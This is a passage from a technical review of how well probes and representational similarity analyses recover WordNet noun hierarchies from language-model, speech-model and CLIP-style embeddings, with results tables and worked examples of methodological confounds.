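| Links between the words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 72.3 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

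Their training pairs included indirect hypernyms, which probably explains much of the difference. They also joined the two vectors in each pair and compared pairs by Euclidean distance. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the squared distance between the specific words plus the squared distance between the general words, so it does not depend on whether the two words within a pair match. A pair can therefore pass because one word resembles the specific words in training and the other resembles the general ones, however many links separate the pair's two words.

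This could also explain a result that looks like reasoning about the hierarchy. When the method correctly accepted A–B and B–C, it accepted A–C 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for all such pairs. If A looks specific enough for the method to accept A–B, and C looks general enough for it to accept B–C, then it is also likely to accept A–C.

### Removing the word or its context

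Llama's activation at *gym* depends on the word itself and on the text before it. To separate these two influences, Cao and colleagues removed one or both and trained new probes on what was left. For ModernBERT and LLaDA, they replaced the word with a mask token. Llama processes text from left to right, so they used its activation at the preceding token, which it computes before reaching the word.

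Context enters a vector through attention, the step in which a model decides how much each token draws on the others. Cao and colleagues disabled it in two ways. In one version, each token could attend only to itself, so nothing from the sentence reached it. In the other, it attended equally to all the tokens available to it and could not pick out the relevant ones. With the word visible or hidden, this gives six conditions. The example below uses invented scores:

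| | Normal attention | Attention to itself only | Equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word visible | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Word hidden | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hiding the word costs 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 in the three columns, an average loss of 0.17. Disabling normal attention costs 0.05 and 0.10 with the word visible and 0.10 twice with it hidden, an average of 0.09. The actual changes for hypernymy were:

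| Score affected | ModernBERT, word / context | LLaDA, word / context | Llama, word / context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links | −0.11 / −0.15 | −0.12 / −0.17 | −0.17 / −0.06 |
| Both orders correct | −0.06 / −0.08 | −0.04 / −0.05 | −0.17 / −0.02 |
| Indirect links | −0.10 / −0.06 | −0.11 / −0.02 | −0.24 / +0.07 |

Llama relied mainly on the word for all three measures, and disrupting its context even improved the score for indirect links. ModernBERT and LLaDA relied somewhat more on context for direct links but more on the word for indirect ones. (One passage in the paper's results has the models the wrong way round, but its tables and discussion agree.)

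Cao and colleagues suggest that context helps more with parent-child pairs because parents and children occur in similar surroundings. In their example, one sentence mentions things formerly "in" school gyms and another mentions areas that "contain" buildings, and both wordings suggest a physical structure. A sentence about recognising "persons, animals or objects" gives few clues that a gym is an object.

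The method may partly explain the difference between the models. Without the word, ModernBERT still has the text on both sides, while Llama has only the text before it, so Llama's larger loss could partly reflect having less context. Disabling attention also puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, which may do more damage than removing the context alone.

If disrupting the context lowers Llama's direct hypernymy score by about 0.06 when the word is visible, the score would still be around 0.19, compared with fastText's 0.12. The remaining lead would come from better or longer vectors for the words themselves.

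### Whether a different probe would find more

The bilinear probe may miss information that the activations contain. Each of its matrices for Llama has nearly 17 million weights (4,096²), and the one for hypernymy was trained on only about 2,000 pairs of senses. Many different matrices would fit those pairs, and most would not generalize to new words. The matrix for fastText has only 90,000 weights. Cao and colleagues also note that a linear separation is only one way a model could encode a relation.

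The choice of layer may matter as well. A model's final layer prepares its output, and the earlier experiments on BERT found hypernymy most clearly in earlier layers. Cao and colleagues did test other layers, but they averaged the activations within four groups of layers, which is too coarse to identify a best layer. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish hypernym, hyponym, synonym, antonym and random pairs, again with no lemmas shared between training and test. The probes labelled 66 percent of hypernym pairs correctly on average over the layers and 75 percent at the best layer, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The information was spread broadly around the middle of the model, with no sharp peak.

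Diera and Scherp also tested direction by swapping the words in each pair. On a test with only hypernym, hyponym and random pairs, the swap lowered accuracy from 88 to 81 percent for hypernym pairs and from 89 to 65 percent for hyponym pairs. The probe thus captured a good deal of information about direction, but its accuracy depended on the order of the words.

These higher scores come from an easier setup. Diera and Scherp put both words into one prompt, such as "The word animal relates to dog", and averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so Llama could relate the words while processing them. In SemCor, the words came from separate sentences, and the probe had to find the relation in two vectors that the model had computed independently.

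A method closer to the model's computation also did better. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Osaka is part of" and used a linear map to approximate the step from the activation for *Osaka* to the activation for *Japan*. They tested the maps on branches of the hierarchy absent from training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The method identified the right parent for 68 percent of places, 72 percent of organisms and 93 percent of organisations, but only 52 percent of research topics.

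They also changed the activations to test whether the model's answer would change too. Subtracting the direction for one parent and adding the direction for another made the new parent more likely than the old one in 57 percent of cases for organisms and 67 percent for places. Llama's predictions therefore depend on these directions at least some of the time, which a probe's accuracy alone could not show.

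Sakata and colleagues made the task easier by keeping only facts that Llama had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, naming the relation in their prompts, and training a separate map for each level of the hierarchy. In an ordinary SemCor sentence about a gym, the model doesn't need to work out that a gym is a building. The SemCor score may therefore be low partly because the model didn't compute this fact at that word, rather than because it hadn't learned it.

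## Probing the whole noun graph in Pythia and Llama 2

A distance probe has to rank every pair of nouns by distance, including the many pairs with no hypernym link. Cao and colleagues' probe could treat all of those unlinked pairs alike. In *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) trained a distance probe on 35,352 noun synsets from across WordNet and tested it on nouns it had not seen. The best Spearman scores were 0.41 for Llama 2 13B, 0.29 for the smaller Pythia 1.4B and about 0.1 for wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recorded sound instead of text.

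The study compares how models and children acquire language. Orhan and colleagues used the same kind of probe for vowel sounds, the noun hierarchy and sentence grammar, and tracked all three through training.

### Choosing one name for each synset

Most common nouns belong to several synsets, so Orhan and colleagues looked for names that belong to only one. They started with each noun synset's list of words. If a list had a word that appeared on no other list, they kept that word and deleted the shared ones from that list. These deletions could leave a shared word on only one list, so they repeated the step.

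The synset for the animal dog, for example, loses *dog* but keeps *domestic dog* and *Canis familiaris*, which appear in no other synset. The synsets for the frankfurter, the cad and the andiron also lose *dog*, because they have words of their own. But *dog* is the only word in another synset, an informal term for a man ("you lucky dog"). If the code follows the published description, *dog* is assigned to that synset, and its target distances are those of a kind of man.

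Some words still had several synsets after this. Orhan and colleagues removed 9,593 of these synsets because they had no hyponyms, reasoning that a word without context should stand for a general sense rather than a very specific one. When a synset still had several unique words, they chose the most frequent. They also dropped names with words missing from LibriSpeech, a corpus of recorded audiobooks, to compare text and speech models on the same nouns.

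The final set covers about 43 percent of WordNet's noun synsets and avoids much of the ambiguity of looking words up by spelling, but it favours longer names such as *domestic dog* because these are more often unique. It contains no verbs, because a probe that only separated nouns from verbs could score highly on a mixed set.

### Training and testing the probe

Orhan and colleagues presented the nouns without surrounding sentences. Each text model apparently read one noun at a time, and the speech models received a synthesised recording of each noun. For nouns of several tokens, they probably averaged the tokens' activations, as they did in a separate analysis of a podcast transcript. Each noun therefore has one fixed vector at each layer. The experiment can show what a model computes from a noun alone, but not what a surrounding sentence adds.

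The probe is Hewitt and Manning's, with a rank of 200. It was trained on sets of 12 nouns (66 pairs each) to match the path lengths between them. An exact fit is impossible in 200 dimensions, but the distances in an approximate fit using random directions would have a standard deviation of only 10 percent of the path length. The limit on rank therefore does not by itself explain a score of 0.41.

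Orhan and colleagues put one fifth of the nouns in the test set and wanted every category, meaning a synset and everything below it, to contribute about a fifth of its members. No simple rule does this for thousands of nested categories at once, so they used simulated annealing, which moves nouns in and out of the test set at random, keeps the moves that improve the balance and sometimes accepts one that worsens it. They removed the nouns missing from LibriSpeech only after the split, so the final balance is approximate.

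Both nouns in a test pair were new to the probe, which rules out the simplest kind of lexical leakage. The roughly 7,000 test nouns form about 25 million pairs. However, the balanced split makes these nouns easier to place, because the training set contains close relatives of nearly all of them. Ravichander and colleagues' probe also did much better on new words from familiar categories than on new categories. The score of 0.41 therefore measures how well the probe places new nouns in a hierarchy whose outline it has already learned.

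### The rise and fall across layers

Scores were low at the first layers of every model, highest around the middle and lower again towards the output. The high range was very wide in Llama 2 13B, where the noun and grammar scores were both above 80 percent of their peaks in 34 of the 40 layers. For nouns, that means above about 0.33. A plot of these layers runs from layer 6 to layer 39, so the six that fell short were apparently the first six.

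Orhan and colleagues take the low early scores to suggest that a linear map can recover little of the noun hierarchy from the vectors that enter the first layer. These vectors are fixed for each token, like static embeddings, and could already encode much of a word's meaning. The scores also suggest that the model needs several layers to combine a name's tokens and locate the name in the hierarchy.

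This does not show that GloVe or word2vec would do badly, because Orhan and colleagues did not run their probe on a static embedding. GloVe has a single vector for the word *angiosperm*, while Llama's input layer has separate vectors for pieces of the word, and their average may not come close to its meaning. When Aspillaga and colleagues gave GloVe and language model vectors the same test, GloVe was only a few points behind.

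The models read each noun alone, so the later layers' advantage cannot come from context in the usual sense either and must come from further processing of the name. One could save the activations from a middle layer of Llama 2 in a table with one row per noun and use them as a static embedding with the same score.

### Model size and training

The table gives each text model's score at its best layer. (The appendix labels these as Pearson correlations, but the main text describes them as Spearman correlations.)

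| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 0.118 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.166 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.22 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 0.27 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0.415 |

The Pythia models trained on the same text and differ only in size. Their score rose by about 0.04 with each doubling in size, with very little variation. Extending this trend gives 0.38 at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 13 billion. The larger Llama 2 model matches the trend and the smaller one scores above it, so their nearly equal scores are thin evidence for Orhan and colleagues' claim that scores level off at 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 also trained on much more text than Pythia, so the two families don't form a single series.

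Some of the growth may come from longer activation vectors, which give the probe many more features to use. Pythia 70M's activations have 512 numbers and Llama 2 13B's have 5,120.

Larger models may also score higher because they have learned more nouns. When Sakata and colleagues compared four models on parent-child facts that all four had answered correctly, the advantage of size disappeared. Their method found the right parent for 90 percent of organisms in Llama 3.2 3B, 75 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 80 percent in Qwen3 14B. The task is different and four models are few, but the result suggests that small models may encode the places of familiar nouns about as well as large models do, and that the large models' higher scores on the whole graph come from nouns that are unfamiliar to the small ones.

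The score of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose gradually over training. A speech model's score rose faster at first and then stopped improving. Orhan and colleagues estimate that the models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much language as a child does, across the structures they tested.

### Shared sounds and shared tokens

The speech model's early gains had little to do with meaning. Orhan and colleagues ran the same test on wav2vec 2.0 models that had learned from French, music or environmental sounds:

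| Training sounds | 30 million parameters | 94 million | 315 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speech | 0.08 | 0.104 | 0.147 |
| French speech | | | 0.126 |
| Music | 0.080 | 0.070 | |
| Environmental sounds | 0.044 | 0.065 | |

At the smallest size, a model trained on music matches the one trained on English, even though it has had almost no chance to learn what English nouns mean. This is because of the nouns' names. *Dog* and *hunting dog* are close in WordNet, and they also sound alike because one contains the other. A probe can pick up this resemblance from any model that represents sound, and keeping training and test nouns separate doesn't prevent this, because the resemblance will also work on new nouns.

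Orhan and colleagues also tried to identify each noun's categories from those of its five nearest neighbours. The model trained on English speech did better than one trained on environmental sounds on 167 of the 187 categories with more than 100 nouns, with an average gain in F1 of about 0.1.

They used the same neighbour test to see whether broad categories form before narrow ones, as theories of simpler neural networks predict. They found no such order. Rodents, primates and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from cats. But they ran the test on a speech model throughout its training, and some of its categories may have formed because the names in them sound alike, so the result is weak evidence about the order in Pythia or Llama.

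Text models could use a similar shortcut, because *dog* and *hunting dog* usually share a token. Suppose the vectors for *hunting* and *dog* are h and d, and a name's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. Then *hunting dog* is at (h + d)/2 and differs from *dog* by (h − d)/2, so it is half as far from *dog* as *hunting* is, whatever the vectors mean. The preference for unambiguous names makes shared tokens more common, since it replaces *dog* with *domestic dog*.

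Orhan and colleagues report no control for this in text models. The simplest control would be to leave out test pairs that share a word. Another would be to probe a text model with random weights, which still receives the same tokens. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) includes the random-we
ights control for a different task, in which a probe recovers relations that a text describes. The relations were clearest around layers 12 to 15 of Llama 3 8B, and untrained models stayed near chance. This doesn't show that untrained models would also stay near chance on WordNet, where the names alone reveal some of the links.

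The other results suggest that shared tokens explain only a small part of Llama's score. The tokens are the same at every layer, but the score is low at the input and rises afterwards. All the Pythia models also use the same tokenizer, yet the score more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest. Pythia 70M's score of 0.118, which is close to those of the speech controls, may be a rough guide to how much names alone can contribute. Larger models might still make better use of shared tokens, for instance by giving the most weight to the last word of a compound, so a direct test would be useful.

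### Broad categories and single links

Orhan and colleagues also trained a probe with only two dimensions to plot the result. In a plot of all the nouns under *mammal* in Pythia 1.4B, the large categories were in sensible positions relative to each other, but the individual links were not recognisable.

Two dimensions can exactly fit a tree of at most three nodes, so training on a larger tree loses most of the detail. Which detail survives depends on how many pairs each kind of error affects. For example, if 1,000 nouns fall into ten groups of 100, about 90 percent of the pairs combine nouns from different groups, while the roughly 1,000 direct links make up 0.2 percent, so placing the groups correctly reduces the total error far more than getting the links right.

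More dimensions allow finer detail, but the objective still gives very little weight to direct links, which make up fewer than one in 10,000 pairs in the full set of 35,352 nouns. Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the wrong priority, since the exact distance between *dog* and *river* is of little use to a model.

Their alternative, a contrastive probe, is also a linear map but does not try to match path lengths. For each noun i, training minimises

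−log( Σ over linked j of e^(−d(i, j)) / Σ over unlinked k of e^(−d(i, k)) )

where d is the squared distance after mapping. The value falls when linked nouns move closer to i or unlinked ones move away. Suppose *bird* is at a squared distance of 1 from *animal*, to which it has a link, and at 2 from *fish* and 4 from *flower*, to which it has none. Moving *fish* from 2 to 3 lowers the value by 0.81. Moving *flower* from 4 to 5 lowers it by only 0.08, because *flower* is already far enough away. The probe therefore concentrates on the nouns it is most likely to confuse with real neighbours.

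To score the probes, Orhan and colleagues sorted the other nouns by their distance from each noun and recorded the positions of its linked nouns. The contrastive probe put linked nouns nearer the top, while the distance probe had the higher Spearman score, so each did better on the measure closest to its own objective. Some plotted ranks are above 10,000, which is more than the number of test nouns, so the lists must include training nouns. Part of the improvement could therefore come from memorising the training nouns' links.

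Both probes generally scored best in the middle to late layers, and their scores improved with model size and training. The contrastive probe also ranked links better in English speech models than in models trained on French, music or environmental sounds. The main findings therefore do not depend on choosing path length as the target.

### Overlap with grammar

In BERT-large, hypernym and dependency distance shared no dimensions at layer 16, although about 16 shared dimensions would be expected by chance. Orhan and colleagues compared the two probes' subspaces in Llama 2 13B on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical subspaces). They found an overlap between 0.038 and 0.042 and concluded that the subspaces are mostly unaligned.

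Chance would produce the same overlap, since two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 200/5,120, or 0.039. Llama's noun hierarchy and grammar are thus no more separate than two unrelated sets of directions would be, whereas BERT's were more separate than chance.

### Why 0.41 and 0.80 are not comparable

BERT-large's hypernym probes scored 0.816 and 0.803, about twice the score of the probe on Llama 2 13B. Neither paper compares the two results, so the explanation given here for the gap is an inference from the designs of the two studies.

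Differences in the probes and models are unlikely to explain the gap in WordNet scores. Orhan and colleagues also trained a grammar probe on the English Web Treebank, the same corpus that Limisiewicz and Mareček used. For dependency distance, Llama 2 13B scored 0.82 and BERT-large scored 0.843. The scores are close on this nearly identical task and differ widely only for WordNet, where the two studies set very different tasks.

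The clearest difference is that Limisiewicz and Mareček's probe could reuse any positions it had memorised for recurring nouns, while the Llama probe had to place nouns it had never seen. The treebank test also counted a noun each time it appeared, which gave common nouns more weight than they have in the whole-graph test, where all nouns count equally.

The scores also use different word pairs. The BERT score averages short rankings of words within one sentence, while the whole-graph score requires distances that are consistent across all nouns. In an invented example, two words are 4 and 6 links from *dog*, and a probe predicts 8 and 10. Two others are 8 and 10 links from *chair*, and the probe predicts 4 and 6. Each ranking is perfect, so their average correlation is 1, but ranking all four distances together gives a correlation of −0.6. WordNet makes this kind of error more likely because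 its links cover unequal differences in meaning.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also included verbs. This difference probably matters least, because no pair combined a noun with a verb, so distinguishing the two could not improve the probe's results.

It is unclear how much each difference contributes. Testing the Llama probe on noun pairs from the same sentence would show the effect of the choice of pairs, and scoring the BERT probe only on nouns absent from its training sentences would show the effect of memorisation.

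### One map for every kind of noun

The whole-graph score may also be low because a single linear map has to cover nouns for animals, tools, feelings and units of time. Sakata and colleagues avoided this by fitting a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Their maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions in models whose activations have 3,072 to 5,120.

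They then used maps from one domain to change the model's answers in another. This worked much less well than using maps within their own domain, and for some combinations it almost never succeeded. The directions that the maps relied on also overlapped less between domains than within them. If each domain needs its own 150 or more directions, a probe with 200 dimensions cannot include them all.

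But a distance probe only has to read the hierarchy, and reading transferred between domains much better than intervention did. For many pairs of domains, a map from one still identified parents fairly accurately in the other. The directions that affect Llama's answers seem to be specific to a domain, while some information about the hierarchy is in directions that domains share. A global probe could use these shared directions, which may be why it reaches even 0.41.

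Concepts were also arranged similarly across domains. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of the domains' sets of vectors by measuring how points join into clusters and loops as the distance allowed between them grows. The average difference was 1.88 between two domains and 4.87 between a domain and a set of nouns drawn from ordinary text. A model could therefore arrange animals and organisations in much the same way but along different directions, in which case separate probes would fit them better than one shared probe.

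Orhan and colleagues report noun probes with 2 and 200 dimensions only. If domain-specific directions limit the score, a probe with 1,000 dimensions should score clearly higher on unseen nouns. If it does not, the score is more likely low because path length poorly describes how the model arranges nouns.

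## Comparing untransformed distances with WordNet

RSA can measure how closely a model's distances follow WordNet's without training a map. One direct comparison with WordNet path length found correlations between 0.36 and 0.49 in models trained on both images and text. For text-only models, the closest evidence is a test of whether the model's distances put a word's relatives in the right order. BERT did only slightly better than chance on that test and worse than fastText.

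### Class names in vision-language models

*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) compared WordNet with CLIP and three families of models derived from CLIP's design. These models train on images with captions, not on text alone, and learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The names of two animals that look alike in photographs can therefore end up with similar vectors, whatever the text about them contains.

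The words were the class names of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes such as dolphin, maple tree and plate. Kim and colleagues calculated the cosine distance between the models' output vectors for each of the 4,950 pairs of classes. This distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these distances and WordNet path lengths, without applying a trained map to the vectors.

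CLIP's vectors lie in flat space, while MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP use hyperbolic space, which is curved and has much more room far from the centre. This suits trees because their number of nodes also grows quickly with depth. The three hyperbolic models are meant to place general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

| Model and size | Senses chosen automatically | 13 classes corrected by hand |
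|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.359 | 0.377 |
| CLIP, base | 0.358 | 0.370 |
| CLIP, large | 0.336 | 0.363 |
| MERU, small | 0.448 | 0.488 |
| MERU, base | 0.428 | 0.489 |
| MERU, large | 0.409 | 0.446 |
| HyCoCLIP, small | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| HyCoCLIP, base | 0.400 | 0.465 |
| PHyCLIP, base | 0.384 | 0.456 |
| PHyCLIP, large | 0.405 | 0.456 |

The automatic method looked up the last word of each class name, took its first three noun senses and kept the shortest path between any two senses of a pair. It therefore treated *maple tree* and *oak tree* as the same *tree*, and its candidate senses included sealing wax for *seal* and a sweater for *turtle*. Kim and colleagues corrected the senses of 13 classes by hand, which affected 24 percent of the pairs. This raised every correlation by 0.01 to 0.10 across all the models they tested, including ones they trained themselves. It also widened the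 gap between HyCoCLIP and CLIP at the base size from 0.04 to 0.095, so the choice of senses matters about as much as the choice of model.

The hyperbolic models' higher scores do not seem to come from hyperbolic geometry. The trained models' embeddings lie so close to the centre that the curvature stretches distances by at most 2.2 percent. When Kim and colleagues retrained HyCoCLIP with a looser lower limit on curvature, the space became about ten times less curved and the correlation rose from 0.462 to 0.508. The hyperbolic models also differ from CLIP in architecture and supervision, which may explain their higher scores.

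If depth in the hierarchy were encoded as distance from the centre, differences in vector length should help to predict path length. Kim and colleagues added these differences to a linear model that already used cosine distance, and tested the improvement with Mantel permutations. In the released hyperbolic models, the differences increased the share of variation explained by at most 0.0013, with p-values from 0.34 to 0.98. The test could reliably detect an increase of 0.02 in the three base-size models where they checked its sensitivity. They used the permutations to test only the effect of vector length, not whether the correlations in the table exceed chance, although correlations this high over 100 classes are unlikely to be accidental.

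The correlations also don't show whether a word is close to its hypernym, because the comparison treats all the classes as leaves of the tree. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five, so only 200 of the 4,950 pairs, or 4 percent, share a superclass. A model could therefore get much of its score by separating animals, plants and man-made objects.

### Orderings of distance around one word

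A hierarchy also implies that some relatives of a word should be nearer than others. In the small organism tree, *bird* should be nearer to its parent *animal* than to its grandparent *organism*. *Probing Pretrained Language Models with Hierarchy Properties* (Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) tests language models for this kind of ordering. Each test item is a word and two of its relatives, and a model passes if the relative expected to be nearer has the smaller distance to the word. Each relative is a parent, a grandparent, a sibling or a "far relative", which shares the word's grandparent but not its parent.

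The items came from WordNet subtrees of 10 to 50 terms, with at most three links from top to bottom. Each ordering had about 14,000 test items, except parent against grandparent, which had 1,400. The input for each concept was its name, the words "is defined as" and its WordNet definition. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of all the tokens and compared concepts by cosine distance. For fastText, they averaged the fixed vectors in the same way. The table gives the percentage of items with the expected order, and its second column shows the path lengths for *bird*.

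| Expected to be nearer | Links from *bird* | fastText | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Sentence-trained RoBERTa | Sentence-trained MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent than grandparent | 1, 2 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Parent than sibling | 1, 2 | 49.9 | 37.9 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| Parent than far relative | 1, 4 | 81.6 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 71.1 | 90.4 | 88.3 |
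| Grandparent than sibling | 2, 2 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 33.7 | 29.6 |
| Grandparent than far relative | 2, 4 | 48.5 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 40.1 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Sibling than far relative | 2, 4 | 78.2 | 74.5 | 76.1 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Average of all six | | 60.3 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

A grandparent and a sibling are both two links away, so path length does not imply that the grandparent is nearer. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues found no expected order in earlier work, so they chose to place the grandparent nearer because it is on the same line of descent. Leaving this ordering out raises the averages to 67.6 for fastText, 60.6 for BERT-base, 64.4 for BERT-large and 59.1 for RoBERTa-large. The models' ranking stays the same, and random distances would still score about 50.

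BERT and RoBERTa usually put siblings nearer than parents, although parents are closer by WordNet path length. This makes sense given what the words mean. A tablespoon and a wooden spoon have more in common than either has with spoons in general, and even the sentence-trained RoBERTa placed *tablespoon* nearer to *wooden spoon* than to *spoon*. Siblings also made up most of the errors involving grandparents. The distances still reflect category boundaries, since all the models put siblings nearer than far relatives at least about three quarters of the time.

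Siblings' definitions often share much of their wording as well as the parent's name, and these shared words directly bring the averages of their fastText vectors closer together. The averages' lead over BERT therefore doesn't show that fastText's vector for the word alone matches WordNet better than BERT's activation does.

The two sentence-trained models, which had learned to give similar sentences similar vectors, easily beat fastText. Distances from a standard BERT or RoBERTa may therefore score low because those models were never trained to make distance measure similarity, even if their vectors contain the information. The RoBERTa-large model that Chen, Lin and Klein trained to predict hypernyms for building taxonomies is a more extreme case. It averaged only 37.7 percent on the test, compared with 53.3 percent for the same model without that training. A classifier can use information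 about hypernyms that does not make a word nearer to its parent.

Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues tested only the final layer, but several probes of BERT detected hypernymy more clearly in earlier layers. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are much smaller and older than current text generators.

### Comparisons with other kinds of similarity

Researchers can use RSA to track a model through training without fitting a new map at each checkpoint. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used it on 153 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. They compared distances between the models' fixed input and output vectors (the token vectors before the first layer and the unembedding vectors).

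None of their reference tables is taxonomic. For meaning, they used human ratings from WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 and distances between GloVe vectors. For grammar, they used parts of speech, tags from Wiktionary and classes of verbs that take similar arguments. They also compared the vectors with word frequency and with random groups of words. This analysis treats the verb classes as flat groups, so two verbs in the same class have distance 0 and there are no levels above the classes.

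The correlation with SimLex approached its final value within 10,000 training steps, about 7 percent of Pythia's training, and the measures of meaning and grammar together peaked at around 15 percent. The pattern was similar in OLMo and in both models' output vectors. The vectors kept changing afterwards, and the largest late changes brought rare words closer to their inflected forms. By contrast, Orhan and colleagues found that hypernym probe scores in a smaller Pythia model rose gradually throughout training. This may be because later layers keep improving after the input vectors have settled, but the two studies also differ in model size and in what they measure.

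The agreement with SimLex is only indirect evidence about WordNet. Path similarity itself correlates with the noun ratings at only 0.58, so a model whose distances agreed with the ratings at, say, 0.5 could have a correlation with path length anywhere from −0.42 to almost 1. Finding out how well the input vectors follow the noun hierarchy would require a table of path lengths among the references.

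The same table could also serve as a reference in a layer-by-layer comparison. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) correlates the cosine similarities between words at every layer of a language model with five reference tables. Two come from word associations and the other three from fastText, BERT and the average of other models, so this analysis has no WordNet reference either.

An older paper, *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023), compared vectors for 20,000 common words in 21 language models with vectors trained on Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and things. Similarity generally increased with model size. The Wikidata vectors reflect many relations besides "is a kind of", so distances between them are not equivalent to WordNet path lengths. The main results also came from trained linear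 maps rather than untransformed distances.

Christiansen and colleagues also ran RSA, but they compared the two distance tables by cosine similarity instead of correlation. Cosine similarity is high even for unrelated tables, because all distances are positive. If the distances in each table vary by about 10 percent around their average, two unrelated tables have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Their correlation would be near zero, because correlation subtracts each table's average first.

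### Concreteness as a hidden cause

Even a proper correlation can come from a property other than the one in the reference table. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025), Iaia, Choksi and colleagues found that concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something one can perceive, accounts for part of the agreement between word vectors and human judgments. They asked 40 German speakers to pick the odd one out from groups of three nouns, and used the 9,880 choices to calculate how similar people found each pair of 40 nouns. The same people then rated the nouns for concreteness.

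| Word vectors | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| BERT-base | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| BERT-large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Iaia and colleagues removed concreteness by training a linear model to predict each word vector from a concreteness rating and subtracting the prediction. This reduced the correlation with human similarity by 20.6 percent on average. The largest drop was 26 percent for word2vec, which would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity reduced the correlations by less than 7.6 percent. The word list partly explains this difference, because they chose nouns that varied widely in concreteness and matched the concrete and abstract ones on the other properties.

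For BERT and GPT-2, this experiment uses the fixed input vectors, averaged over a word's tokens. So the lead of fastText and word2vec doesn't show that they match human judgment better than contextual activations do.

The comparison here was with human judgments, but the same problem is likely with WordNet. The root *entity* has *physical entity* and *abstraction* directly below it, so the path between a concrete noun and an abstract one usually passes through the root and is long. Vectors that encoded only concreteness would also place such pairs far apart, so their distances would correlate with path length even without any finer categories.

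A partial correlation shows how much agreement is left after accounting for concreteness. Suppose a model's distances correlate at 0.4 with path length and at 0.5 with differences in concreteness, and that these two correlate with each other at 0.6. The partial correlation between the model and path length is then

(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.14

Limiting the comparison to concrete nouns is a simpler check. Kim and colleagues' correlations already pass it, because the CIFAR-100 classes are all things that can appear in a photograph. A broad division, such as living things versus artefacts, could still have a similar effect on those correlations.

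### Why long distances are harder to measure

Cosine distance may also give a good measure of small differences in meaning and a poor one of large differences. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain how this could happen. They consider vectors of length 1 and assume that, for nearby concepts, cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the concepts. It equals 1 when d is 0 and falls as d grows. For a short distance, the squared straight-line distance between the two vectors is then

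2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)·d²

where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. A short step between vectors is therefore proportional to the step between concepts. Adding up many short steps gives the length of a longer path:

length among the vectors = √(−2g′(0)) × length among the concepts

The assumption puts no constraint on the cosine similarity of concepts that are far apart. For example, let the similarity be e^(−d²/10):

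| Distance between concepts | Cosine distance | Sum of one-unit steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 3.49 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 6.98 |

The cosine distances are in the right order, so their Spearman correlation with the true distances is 1, but their Pearson correlation is only 0.79. With real vectors, a little noise would also scramble the order of the long distances, because the cosine distances for true distances of 8 and 16 differ by just 0.002. How often words occur together might cause the same levelling off, since this frequency falls roughly exponentially with path length in the data analysed in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

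Modell and colleagues tested their account on colours, years and dates. For dates, they took vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model and kept the few directions along which the vectors varied most. They linked each date to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between dates through these links. The route lengths had a 0.97 correlation with the number of days between the dates, counted around the yearly cycle. Cosine similarity did not track the number of days between dates that were far apart.

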